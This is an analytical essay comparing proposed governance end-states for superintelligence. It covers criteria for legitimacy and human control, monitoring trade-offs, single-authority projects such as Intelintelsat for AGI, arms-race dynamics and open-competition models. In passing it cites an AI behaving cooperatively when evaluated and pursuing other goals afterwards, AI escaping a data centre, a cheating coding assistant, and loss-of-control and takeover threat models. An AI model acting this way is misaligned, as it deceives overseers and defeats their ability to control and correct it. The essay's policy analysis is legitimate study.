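Exclusivity and stability are good in a benevolent regime, but in a cruel one they would make the cruelty permanent. Securing those two first and hoping for benevolence later is therefore a mistake. Casper calls it a tenuous hope that extreme power will make its holders more altruistic, and he thinks a tenable regime probably needs a constitution with checks and balances. Benevolence is also the hardest condition to inspect, because inspectors can list who has access to a model's weights but can't observe a government's future intentions. They can, however,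 check whether anyone outside the regime could overrule it if its intentions changed.

### Criteria that divide people

Almost everyone would accept some version of Casper's conditions, but people disagree much more about how far to limit concentrated power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats neither concentration nor wide diffusion as automatically safe, because the consequences depend on whether people can contest decisions and hold someone accountable. A limit also has to specify which kind of power it covers. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, distinguish economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical power. A cap on each country's compute might limit economic and physical power, but a company whose AI assistant most people consult every day would still greatly influence what they believe.

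Consent raises a different difficulty, because an AI might be able to talk almost anyone into almost any deal. Bostrom and colleagues call such an AI a "super-persuader" and suggest that consent might count only if the person had a qualified AI adviser. The same difficulty would apply to a treaty, or to a referendum on one.

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, treat legitimacy as a limit on which solutions are admissible, so greater efficiency cannot make up for its absence. Their reason is partly practical. An arrangement coordinates people only as long as they accept it, and once they don't, they resist it, evade it or leave. Someone who cares mainly about results can accept this point and still want exceptions. For example, few people would insist on public deliberation before shutting down a data centre whose AI was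 escaping.

People can keep formal authority over an AI system after losing the ability to exercise it. Trivedi and colleagues describe a hospital system in which junior radiologists learn from an AI's annotations, senior ones lose their skills through disuse, and the AI learns from doctors who merely confirm its suggestions. A doctor still signs each report, but fewer and fewer doctors could tell if it was wrong. An officer who approved every AI recommendation without understanding it would satisfy the pledge that Bessent described after the Shenzhen talks. A criterion of human control therefore has to cover skill, information and time to think as well as formal authority.

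We do not know whether AI systems have interests, and the answer affects what would count as success. Bostrom and colleagues use "mind crime" for computation that is wrong in itself, such as running a sentient program in misery. They worry that people will overlook it because a digital mind has no face and may be unable to express distress. It is also unclear what would harm such a mind, which might perceive the same treatment quite differently from an animal. For now, a workable criterion would require a regime to look for evidence of sentience and act on any it finds. Even this could conflict with safety if treating a digital mind humanely ruled out switching it off.

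The sharpest dispute in 2026 has been about speed. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, which in this case is ordinary ageing. Counting only the interests of people who already exist, he finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. About 60 million people, or 0.7 per cent of humanity, die each year. If a safe superintelligence could give very long lives to everyone still alive when it arrived, then on a rough calculation a year's delay would be worthwhile only if it cut the risk of catastrophe by about 0.7 percentage points. A year of safety research might well do that early on, but it might not later.

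Someone who also cares about future generations would wait much longer, because extinction would prevent those generations from existing, while a few years' delay would do them little harm. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom said he wouldn't argue that counting only existing people is correct, or that it is the view he would endorse all things considered. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless read the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. The disagreement is partly about whose lives count and partly about how quickly research reduces the risk, and a criterion for speed should treat these questions separately.

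### When the governed cannot follow their governors

Several of these criteria depend on people being able to judge those who govern them. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of accountable government have always tacitly assumed this ability. A diligent citizen can follow a judge's 200-page opinion because the two have similar minds. Rost calls this rough parity cognitive comparability.

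Rost tests an authority against six criteria: legitimacy, accountability, corrigibility (whether people can correct the authority or shut it down), non-domination (whether they can contest its power, however kindly it uses it), subsidiarity (whether it handles only what lower levels of government can't) and resilience. Rost first applied each to an existing institution. Central banks do quite well on accountability, because they publish minutes, they testify to legislators and their leaders can be replaced. Emergency powers do less well on corrigibility. The Roman dictator Cincinnatus resigned after sixteen days in 458 BC, but modern emergency powers have tended to outlast their emergencies. On subsidiarity, the EU has a warning procedure, which twelve national parliaments used in 2012 to object to a draft law on collective action by workers. The European Commission withdrew the draft, but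 said it did so because governments didn't support it.

Rost then applied the criteria to an imagined superintelligence that sincerely tries to do its job under a limited mandate, with human override powers and regular reauthorisation. It still fails four of the six, for reasons built into the arrangement. Two of the failures look like hard but familiar problems of institutional design. Legislatures would keep giving it new tasks because it did the old ones so well, which clear legal boundaries might prevent. It would also be a single point of failure, which having several AI systems check one another might fix. The failures of legitimacy and non-domination are more fundamental. If people can't follow the system's reasons even with full access to them, they can't judge whether those reasons are acceptable, and a legal power to override the system is worth little if they can't use it effectively.

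Rost's most useful finding for setting criteria is that legitimacy, accountability and non-domination would weaken together with a superintelligence, because all three depend on the overseers' ability to evaluate what it does. A central bank, by contrast, can be secretive and still answer to legislators, so one check makes up for another. An end-state for superintelligence that appeared to meet all three criteria might really have only one safeguard.

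Rost considers the objection that democratic criteria are bound to fail a being defined as beyond human understanding, and replies that the criteria gave mixed results for existing institutions. This only partly answers the objection, because Rost calls a gap in ability "radical" when it is wide enough to weaken the checks, which makes the claim that radical gaps weaken them nearly true by definition. It remains unclear how wide the gap would be in each kind of decision. People can often check an answer they could never have found, such as a mathematical proof. They are much worse at judging a policy whose effects take decades to appear, especially if the system that chose the policy can also influence the statistics used to judge it.

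If cognitive comparability fails, an end-state could keep AI below the level at which people can no longer judge it, or confine its authority to fields where they can assess results, as Rost suggests. It could also give citizens AI advisers, but they would then have to trust the advisers, which makes alignment even more important. Keeping AI out of government would not be enough by itself, because a human cabinet with superintelligent advice could open much the same gap with citizens who had none.

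### Whose values count

Bostrom and colleagues tried to stay neutral between the views and interests of influential actors, so most of humanity would have to be represented by others. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) addresses who should be represented more directly, because it treats the first AGI project as a possible world government. It argues for a coalition of democracies rather than a vote of all countries, partly because of the numbers involved. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people multiplies the number by a hundred million, while extending representation to all eight billion multiplies it by less than a hundred. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join the project.

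The numbers favour a coalition over a dictator, but they give little information about the people left out. A hundred million voters in similar rich countries may be less varied than a smaller group drawn from around the world. Excluded governments can also steal model weights, cut corners on safety or attack data centres, so Forethought wants outsiders to receive large benefits and credible promises that the project will respect their sovereignty. Most beings who will live with the result have no vote under either scheme because they do not exist yet, including digital minds, if those matter.

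Forethought would also fix each country's voting weight, so that no country could gain power by multiplying its population. It admits that the weights could become badly out of proportion over time.

### Minimum conditions and trade-offs

A minimum condition rules out any end-state that fails it, while a tradable criterion lets a strong result on another criterion make up for a weak one. Minimum conditions make sense only for permanent losses that nothing could compensate for, such as extinction or a dictatorship nobody can remove. Slow access to new medicines is terrible for those who need them, but later generations can still have the medicines, so speed of access is better treated as tradable.

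If there are so many minimums that no candidate passes, the present situation continues, although it might fail as badly as the rejected candidates. Rost considers a proposal inadequate if it fails any one of the six criteria, but grants that existing institutions don't meet all six perfectly. It makes sense to apply the same list to the status quo, and to set minimums no higher than the best existing institutions reach unless the danger justifies it.

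Under deep uncertainty, the parties can't test a minimum such as "less than a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction a year", because they have no agreed way to measure the risk. They can test capacities. A government could sort its criteria like this:

| Criterion | Role | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk of extinction | minimum | whether anyone could train or copy a dangerous system unnoticed |
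| No permanent dictatorship | minimum | whether bodies outside the ruling group can halt the AI, as shown in a yearly drill |
| Human control | minimum for irreversible decisions | whether overseers catch planted errors without AI help |
| Consent and legitimacy | minimum for procedure, tradable beyond it | whether affected countries can challenge decisions and sometimes win |
| Shared benefits | minimum floor, tradable above it | income and health of the poorest people, members or not |
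| Interests of AI systems | conditional minimum | whether independent reviewers look for signs of suffering before mass copying |
| Speed of benefits | tradable | years between a discovery and its general use |

The sorting is open to dispute. Someone who accepts Bostrom's surgery comparison would give speed a far larger role, and someone confident that machines can't suffer would drop the row for AI systems.

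Any measure also loses value once people have a reason to satisfy it. Trivedi and colleagues point out that people and systems change their behaviour when they are measured, which weakens the link between the measure and its purpose. One of their examples is an AI model that behaves cooperatively during evaluation and pursues other goals afterwards. An AI's operator should therefore not choose the planted errors or know the date of the drill, and inspectors should change their methods from time to time.

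### Monitoring against catastrophe and tyranny

Conditional stabilisation may call for intrusive surveillance, which may help to entrench a tyranny. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) notes that AI greatly reduces the cost and labour of mass surveillance, and that its use also spreads outside authoritarian states. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds the risks of lie detection and, more worryingly, of AI supporters whose loyalty never wavers, whereas human police sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. On the other side, *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the nearly tautological point that preventing human extinction requires the power to prevent it to exist somewhere, whether in one place or many.

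Suppose an official believes that global monitoring would cut the risk of extinction this century from 10 per cent to 4, but raise the risk of permanent tyranny from 3 per cent to 7. Extinction becomes 6 points less likely and tyranny 4 points more likely, so monitoring is worthwhile if tyranny is less than one and a half times as bad as extinction. A second official agrees about the risk of tyranny but thinks monitoring would cut the risk of extinction only from 2 per cent to 1. On these estimates, monitoring is worthwhile only if tyranny is less than a quarter as bad as extinction. No evidence will settle their dispute soon, but they can redesign the monitoring.

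The criteria might first address what monitoring covers. As long as dangerous AI needs large data centres, inspectors can monitor buildings and chips without reading private messages. If developers release such systems for anyone to copy, monitoring may have to extend into people's homes. A government that cares mostly about liberty therefore has good reason to support strict control of dangerous model weights early on.

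The officials could also limit what the monitors remember. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggests using AI systems as monitors and wiping their memories. Such a monitor could raise an alarm about someone assembling a pathogen and keep nothing about anyone else, so a later regime would have no archive to search. Wiping memories would not stop that regime from adding strikers or journalists to the list of things that trigger an alarm, so any change to the list should need the agreement of several governments that distrust one another. A separate body with human officers should decide how to respond to alarms. Those officers would take longer than a machine, and in an emergency the delay could matter.

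Suppose the redesigned system is slightly less effective, and the first official expects it to cut extinction risk to 5 per cent while raising the risk of tyranny only to 4 per cent. This official would accept it unless they thought tyranny at least five times as bad as extinction. The second official, who expects extinction risk to fall from 2 per cent to 1.2 per cent, would accept it if they thought tyranny less than four-fifths as bad. If both think tyranny is half as bad as extinction, they would disagree about the original system but both accept this one, even though they still disagree about the probability of extinction. The second official's acceptance now depends mainly on believing the 4 per cent estimate, and therefore on whether a future government could rewrite the alarm list on its own.

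## End-states in which one authority controls the most powerful AI

Inspection would be easier if only one organisation in the world could build the most powerful AI. That organisation might be a national government, a bloc of allies or an international body. If it could block every challenge to its position, it would be what Bostrom calls a singleton, so its supporters have to explain who would control it and what would happen if those people proved unfit.

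Four proposals are specific enough to compare. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted and defended an American government project in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed an "entente" of democracies in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis designed a *Multinational AGI Consortium*, or MAGIC (2023), as the world's only developer of advanced AI. MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI", drafted for Forethought in January 2026, takes its name and much of its structure from the organisation that built the first global satellite network.

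| | US government project | Entente | MAGIC | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls | the president, through officials whom the Senate confirms | member governments, with no stated voting rule | the signatory states together | member states by weighted vote, the US holding 52 per cent |
| What is permitted | military use by the government only, civilian use by companies later | development by companies in member countries | advanced AI inside the consortium only, narrow AI anywhere | training above 10<sup>27</sup> operations only with the project's approval |
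| How it is enforced | secrecy at home, a military lead abroad | chip export controls and military superiority | a global moratorium on outside development | exclusion from AI trade, kill switches, divided model weights |
| Who benefits | allies, and countries that give up their own projects | countries that support the coalition | all signatories | investors, and every country in good standing |
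| How it ends or changes | civilian uses open up once the danger has passed, with no date | rivals eventually accept the coalition's terms | it prepares the way for permanent regulation | new terms within five years of AGI, and by 2045 at the latest |

### One government in charge

Aschenbrenner's main claim is a forecast that the US government will take charge of superintelligence by 2027 or 2028, whatever anyone prefers. He expects the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily, perhaps on terms like the Pentagon's contracts with Boeing. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power. In December 2026 the strongest American models still come from competing companies. A president who wanted to change that might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the executive control the distribution of supplies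 and compel companies to accept defence contracts. According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), using the Act this way might amount to a ban on frontier training runs outside the government's project.

Aschenbrenner bases the terms he would offer other countries on nuclear history. Close allies would pool their resources, as Churchill and Roosevelt did in the Quebec Agreement of 1943, when they promised not to use the bomb against each other, or against anyone else without mutual consent. A wider group of countries would share in the peaceful benefits and get a promise that the United States wouldn't use superintelligence to attack them. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects.

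*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes Aschenbrenner as saying that the United States should make the offer to China once it is clearly going to win, because Beijing would then have no better option. But by then Beijing would be unable to punish the United States for breaking its promise, and until then it would have a strong reason to sabotage the American project.

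Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher examined the same scenario, as the "US National Project", in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* and rejected it. The project would have to stay ahead of other countries, keep its technology from terrorists, avoid war, overcome any limits in hardware or software, align its systems, turn its lead into a decisive advantage, and prevent an authoritarian power grab at home. They credit it with limiting proliferation and see a low risk of misuse, but high risks of war, loss of control and bad lock-in, meaning a harmful state of affairs that becomes practically impossible to change.

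### A coalition of democracies

Amodei's entente would secure the supply chain for advanced chips, deny them to adversaries and use AI to gain military superiority. It would then offer AI's benefits to countries that supported it, isolating its rivals until they preferred the same bargain. Amodei hoped this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the year the Soviet Union collapsed. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) says the phrase gives the Russian and Chinese governments clear reason to fear for their security.

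Amodei did not specify how the members would vote, or what they would do if one of them stopped being a democracy. In 80,000 Hours' *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (2026), MacAskill argued that the second possibility is a reason to form a coalition. He thinks any one democracy has a reasonable chance of turning authoritarian during the transition, but that five are unlikely to all do so. If each had a 20 per cent chance and the risks were independent, the chance that all five turned authoritarian would be about 1 in 3,000.

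The five members' fates would not be independent, since the same technology and crises would affect them all. The coalition could also fail without all five democracies collapsing. If one member hosts half the data centres, whether it stays democratic matters far more than whether the others do. MacAskill's better argument is that the members would probably write a constitution forbidding their AI to help any head of government stage a coup, because each would fear the others' leaders.

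A coalition may be safer than a single government for the people inside it, but it is harder for outsiders to resist. Forethought points out that other countries could restrain a leading government by threatening war or by withholding equipment for making chips. Withholding equipment would not work against a coalition that included the whole semiconductor supply chain.

### International projects, from CERN to Intelsat

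People who want governments to develop AI together often call for a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory that twelve governments founded in the 1950s. CERN's members pay according to national income, and each has one vote. Its convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results available. The funding model would suit AI quite well, but the duty to publish would not if the results included the weights of a dangerous model. The proposed Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) would keep the shared funding and replace openness with strict security. The proposal leaves aside whether governments would ever agree to the moratorium it needs on advanced AI development elsewhere.

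Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes Intelsat as a precedent with detailed voting rules. In the early 1960s the United States had the technology to build a satellite network alone, but it chose to share the work, partly to win over developing countries in the Cold War and partly to prevent a monopoly by the telephone company AT&T. The interim agreements of 1964 gave the United States 60.1 per cent of the votes and kept its share above half. But fourteen kinds of important decision required another 12.5 per cent from other members. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 per cent between them, so the Americans needed some European support. For some of these decisions the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days, so the Europeans could not block them indefinitely.

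The network covered every continent by 1969. The permanent agreements took effect in 1973 and capped the American share at 40 per cent, so the United States gave up its majority, as it had expected to. It lost much less than a government would lose by sharing control of superintelligence.

MacAskill's nine founders are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. He leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join. The United States would decide most matters alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders.

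Companies could buy up to 23 per cent of the equity, but their shares would carry no votes. If they bought the full 23 per cent, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 per cent, or just over two-thirds of the votes. Only the requirement for the founders' consent would then limit American power over major decisions, and MacAskill's draft treaty omits that requirement.

He also relies on hardware. Leaders of all the founding states would have access to kill switches in the project's data centres, half of which would be in the United States. If the technology allows, each founder would also hold an encrypted part of the model weights, and nobody could use the weights unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. Both measures guard against the American government seizing the data centres once it has AGI. They would have to withstand engineers with physical control of the buildings and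 plenty of time.

### The Baruch Plan

Governments have tried once to negotiate an international monopoly on a dangerous technology. In early 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, a group of American advisers including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer concluded that inspection alone would fail. The same mines and plants could supply reactors or bombs, so inspectors would have to guess what the owners intended. If an international authority owned everything dangerous, any national enrichment plant would be a violation, whatever its purpose.

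The financier Bernard Baruch presented an amended version of their scheme, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. The plan called for an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, from uranium mines to the plants that made bomb material. It would license and inspect the rest, including research and power reactors that used safer material, and promote peaceful uses. Baruch added punishments for violators and insisted that no Security Council member could use its veto to protect them.

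The two sides disagreed about the order of the steps. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its stock and hand over its knowledge only after the control system was working. The Soviet government would have had to open its territory and abandon its own project while the Americans still had a monopoly. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that governments first ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks within three months, with controls to follow. The Americans would then have disarmed with no assurance that inspections would come.

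The veto was equally contentious, because most UN members then sided with Washington and the Soviet government saw its veto as its main protection against them. At the end of December the UN's atomic commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Without Soviet consent the plan went no further, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

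*International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), by Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, covers the history of the Baruch Plan. Zaidi and Dafoe found that radical schemes can win broad support when a technology threatens everyone's survival, but that the support may be tenuous and cynical. It's not clear that better terms would have saved the plan. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and the Americans tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, during the talks.

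The order of steps would be at least as hard to settle for AI, because a government can dismantle bombs in front of inspectors but can't prove that it has deleted every copy of a model's weights. MacAskill's project avoids the Security Council and its vetoes. He acknowledges that this makes China less likely to take part, and that China may race or fight instead.

### The case for a single authority

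Aschenbrenner describes a decision that he thinks only a single authority could make well. Safety tests on a new model give ambiguous results and its developers consider delaying the next training run by three months, but intelligence reports suggest that China has stolen the weights and is catching up. Competing companies would struggle to accept the delay, because none could be sure that the others would do the same. A single Western project with a healthy lead could use some of that lead to work on safety. MacAskill wants a monopoly partly because it could slow down, and adds that it could also develop the less dangerous uses of AI first.

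Having a single developer also means fewer chances for somebody to make a fatal mistake. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) mentions the "unilateralist's curse", by which the least cautious actor determines the outcome for everyone. If each of five developers has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging its system safe, the chance that at least one does so is about 23 per cent. With one developer, the chance is 5 per cent, unless the lack of rivals and outside critics makes that developer worse at judging.

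The third consideration is whether central control would limit proliferation. Aschenbrenner doubts that any private company could stop Chinese intelligence from stealing model weights if the theft were a top priority for China. A government could vet and monitor researchers and guard the data centres. This advantage may shrink as more countries join, since MacAskill lists the number of participating countries as a possible security weakness.

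Any monopoly would also become harder to enforce over time. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people develop superintelligence on widely accessible hardware. Unless the authority was willing to monitor private homes, it would then have to use its own AI to defend against whatever others built.

### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman accept the premises of those who want the United States to race to superintelligence, and argue that these premises make racing dangerous. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, which would take a sudden leap in capability and a way to defeat rivals' nuclear forces. It also assumes that governments understand this and put their survival first. A rival government that did so would see an American project as a threat to its existence, and might attack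 data centres and chip factories before the project was finished. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited.

Rivals might stay calm if they did not understand what superintelligence could do, but then they would not be racing either. The United States might try to hide the project, although its demand for electricity and chips would probably reveal it. Rivals might hold back from attacking because they expected to win, but the race would then be so close that nobody would have months to spare for safety. To keep its lead, the United States would also have to prevent theft of the weights, which would give rivals more reason to attack.

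The same assumptions make losing control of the AI more likely and more harmful. An AI that could defeat every rival army could presumably defeat its makers' army too. The rapid improvement that produced it would leave them little time to develop ways to control it.

Supporters of racing might reply that it is unwise but unavoidable, as in a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reconstructs this view with illustrative payoffs. Each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0, so each does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think that a lone racer would do much worse because of the risks of war, loss of control and tyranny at home. In their version, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and the other country 0. They call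 this a trust dilemma, because each side prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to.

With these payoffs, a government should hold back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. That threshold depends heavily on the value of winning. If the lone racer's payoff were 9 instead of 2, the chance would have to be more than one in two. An official who expects victory to be safe and very rewarding therefore needs far more reassurance that the rival will hold back than one who expects victory to end in a coup or a catastrophe.

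Katzke and Futerman also show how two governments could enter a race that both would rather avoid. If American officials see a 10 per cent chance that their own superintelligence would escape control, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if they don't, an outcome they consider equally bad, they will build it. An agreement that reduced the 20 per cent to below 10 would reverse the decision, so Katzke and Futerman hope verification can make such an agreement possible. They think inspectors could easily tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI. That looks harder now that the companies that say they are on course for superintelligence also sell their models to the public.

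### Being overtaken, war and loss of control

Rendall and colleagues identify three dangers in a race: a rival might win it, it might lead to war, or humanity might lose control of the AI. They consider loss of control the worst, and think an analysis that leaves it out is drastically incomplete.

They are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a rival would attack. Political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power going to war with another over activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and China might do the same if American AI were visibly improving itself. Some strategists propose using this danger as a deterrent through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which each state threatens to sabotage the other's project. War could also start by miscalculation. AI is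 harder to count than planes or missiles, so both sides might enter a crisis believing they would win. A state falling behind might hand launch decisions to machines, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent.

Rendall and colleagues think Aschenbrenner's plan depends on several things he takes for granted: that China won't launch a preventive war, that Washington can intimidate or disarm Beijing at an acceptable cost, and that the American government will want a safety regime once it has won. They see little sign of that last condition in the Trump administration.

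They also doubt that a race is under way. China has not shown the secrecy that marked the nuclear arms race, and Washington's repeated loosening of chip export controls suggested to them that it was not racing consistently either. November's tighter rules on remote access to chips weaken the evidence about Washington a little. They worry most that talk of a race could start one. They would prefer to share safety research even without a treaty, because no state gains when a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

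### Seizure of power by insiders

An AI that could dominate other countries could also help its controllers dominate their own. Aschenbrenner uses this as an argument against private laboratories. He says a chief executive with superintelligence could stage a coup without the staff's cooperation, because AI would have replaced most of them. The same reasoning applies to the head of a government project.

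Aschenbrenner argues that the American armed forces could already seize power, and that courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders have prevented it. He adds that the special governance structures of AI companies collapsed the first time they were tested. He has a point about the companies, but generals can prevent a coup by refusing orders only if the coup needs their obedience, and one carried out by an army of AI systems might not. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the AI itself would have to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions. Deciding on those principles takes time and public debate, both of which are scarce in a secret race.

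Some safeguards don't depend on the AI's principles. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* covers rules for pausing, a board with binding authority and protection for whistleblowers. These would help, although the president would still appoint or command many of the people involved. A coalition brings in governments that the president can't dismiss. But when Rob Wiblin told MacAskill that people online had called his international project a perfect setup for a power grab, MacAskill agreed that this was the main worry. He defended the project as better than an American one, which he thinks is the likely alternative.

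### Would AI cancel nuclear deterrence?

Aschenbrenner and many of his critics assume that superintelligence could locate every submarine and mobile launcher, or build a missile defence that nothing penetrates. The political scientist James Fearon questions this. Rendall and colleagues report his argument that rivals could respond with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Deterrence might also survive a nearly perfect missile shield. If a country has 300 warheads left after a first strike and the shield stops 99 per cent of them, three still get through, and few governments would accept the loss of three cities.

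If Fearon is right, a lead in AI would not be enough to create a singleton. The leading state would be richer and better armed than China, but it could not disarm China. It would have much less to gain by winning the race, and China would have less reason to attack.

Rendall and colleagues are not persuaded by Fearon. They compare people who speculate about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. They also reject his complaint that nobody can usefully define an intelligence nobody can yet conceive of, noting that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine. Even if Fearon is right about the technology, a government that wrongly believed its deterrent was about to fail might still strike first.

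### What each candidate has to assume

All four proposals assume that someone will solve alignment, or will notice in time that nobody has. Amadori and colleagues find that this assumption separates people who expect the first owner of superintelligence to dominate the world from people who expect it to escape everyone's control. The proposals differ in who has to solve the problem, how quickly, and whose honesty they depend on.

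| | About alignment | About the controllers |
|---|---|---|
| US government project | researchers solve it quickly, or the lead is long enough to wait | a few officials act on bad test results, and later share power that nobody could take from them |
| Entente | every developer in the coalition solves it | the strongest member never turns its superiority on the others |
| MAGIC | one team solves it in the time that the moratorium buys | the staff admit to failures that no outside laboratory can reproduce |
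| Intelsat for AGI | the AI keeps to a constitution that no single member can override | the US government leaves the kill switches working and renegotiates when the interim terms expire |

Solving alignment would not protect against dishonest controllers, because an obedient AI would serve them too. The founders of Intelsat for AGI could test the kill switches in advance, for example by letting a Dutch or Japanese officer shut down an American data centre without notice, but it is hard to think of a similar test for a promise to give up power.

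## End-states in which many develop AI under limits, or nobody does

Since promises to give up power are hard to test, some people would rather nobody gained so much of it. Many companies and countries could continue developing AI and keep one another in check, or governments could ban the most dangerous kind everywhere.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, favours competition combined with heavy investment in defences, which he calls defensive acceleration. Bostrom has proposed Open Global Investment, in which private companies build AGI and people worldwide own shares in them. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic would allow many developers but hold them below capability thresholds until their safeguards improve. Andrea Miotti, who co-designed MAGIC and founded the campaign group ControlAI, argues for prohibiting superintelligence. MIRI wants a halt until researchers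 have good reason to think they can continue safely.

| | Defensive acceleration | Open Global Investment | Capability thresholds | Permanent ban | Halt until confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls | companies, states and individuals, each for themselves | companies and their shareholders, under the host government's rules | companies, below limits that an agency or shared standards set | every government on its own territory | governments acting together |
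| What is permitted | almost everything, with defensive technology first | AGI development by well-governed companies | models below the limit, and stronger ones with proven safeguards | AI short of superintelligence | AI well behind the frontier |
| How it is enforced | liability law, and defences that work against any attacker | company law, and protection of investors against seizure | outside evaluators and a power to block models | export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence | monitoring of chips and data centres |
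| Who benefits | users everywhere, early | shareholders, and whoever taxes them | customers, somewhat later | people who would have borne the risk | the same people, with the gains postponed |
| How it ends or changes | no end date, with an emergency cut in compute | no end date, with treaties added where feasible | limits rise as safety methods and people's abilities improve | only by repeal or collapse | when researchers can justify resuming |

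### Open competition and better defences

In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Buterin argued that some technologies help defenders more than attackers, and that societies should develop those faster. His examples include vaccines, clean indoor air and secure software. He distrusts central control, so he favours defences that protect people without anyone having to decide who is dangerous.

Infectious disease shows how such a defence works. If each infected person passes a virus to three others, the outbreak dies out once filters, masks and vaccines together block more than two thirds of infections, even if nobody finds out who made the virus. But an attacker can study the defences before choosing a weapon. If each infected person passed the virus to ten others, the defences would have to block more than 90 per cent of infections.

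In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about defensive acceleration. They think biological weapons are much easier to make than to defend against, and they expect companies to release very capable models that anyone can copy. They rate the risks of misuse and loss of control as high in a lightly regulated world. They also doubt that such a world would last, because they expect governments to step in once AI matters enough to their armies and economies.

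Defenders have better prospects in software, because they own the code and can search it first. Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. In April it kept its Mythos model from wide release because of its skill at cyberattacks, as Miotti recounts in the magazine Persuasion. Such a delay gives defenders a head start until somebody publishes a model of similar ability. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, Buterin went beyond defences and suggested building the capacity to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed a weekly approval, which would cover either all the chips or none.

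The broader case for light regulation is that AI may change society slowly enough for ordinary institutions to cope. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between AI methods, applications and adoption, and expect large economic effects to take decades, as electricity's did. They would concentrate on resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb shocks, and they think drastic measures against superintelligence would do harm if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. They also consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent.

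AI methods have since improved very quickly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated this autumn that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly with the help of AI. Hospitals and law courts could still be slow to adopt AI, but slow adoption offers little protection against dangers inside AI companies, which can arise before the rest of the economy adopts the technology.

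Alex Amadori argues in *The Three Filters* that competing companies will make AI only as safe as it has to be for customers to use it. An engineer, for example, will put up with a coding assistant that cheats as long as the engineer usually catches the cheating. Amadori, who works for ControlAI, doubts that several superintelligent powers could balance one another for long, because an advantage in AI helps its holder gain a larger one. He sees two ways a balance could last. AI might reach the physical limits of its usefulness in war before anyone pulled far ahead, or AI systems might enforce a deal between the powers, which would require someone to have already built trustworthy superintelligence. Fearon's argument that nuclear deterrence could survive superintelligence offers a third.

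### A share for everyone

Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) describes a model in which one or more existing companies develop AGI within a framework set by the host government. The companies would strengthen their corporate governance and encourage people and funds from many countries to buy shares, and governments would make those shares harder to expropriate. International agreements could come later, to the extent countries could reach them.

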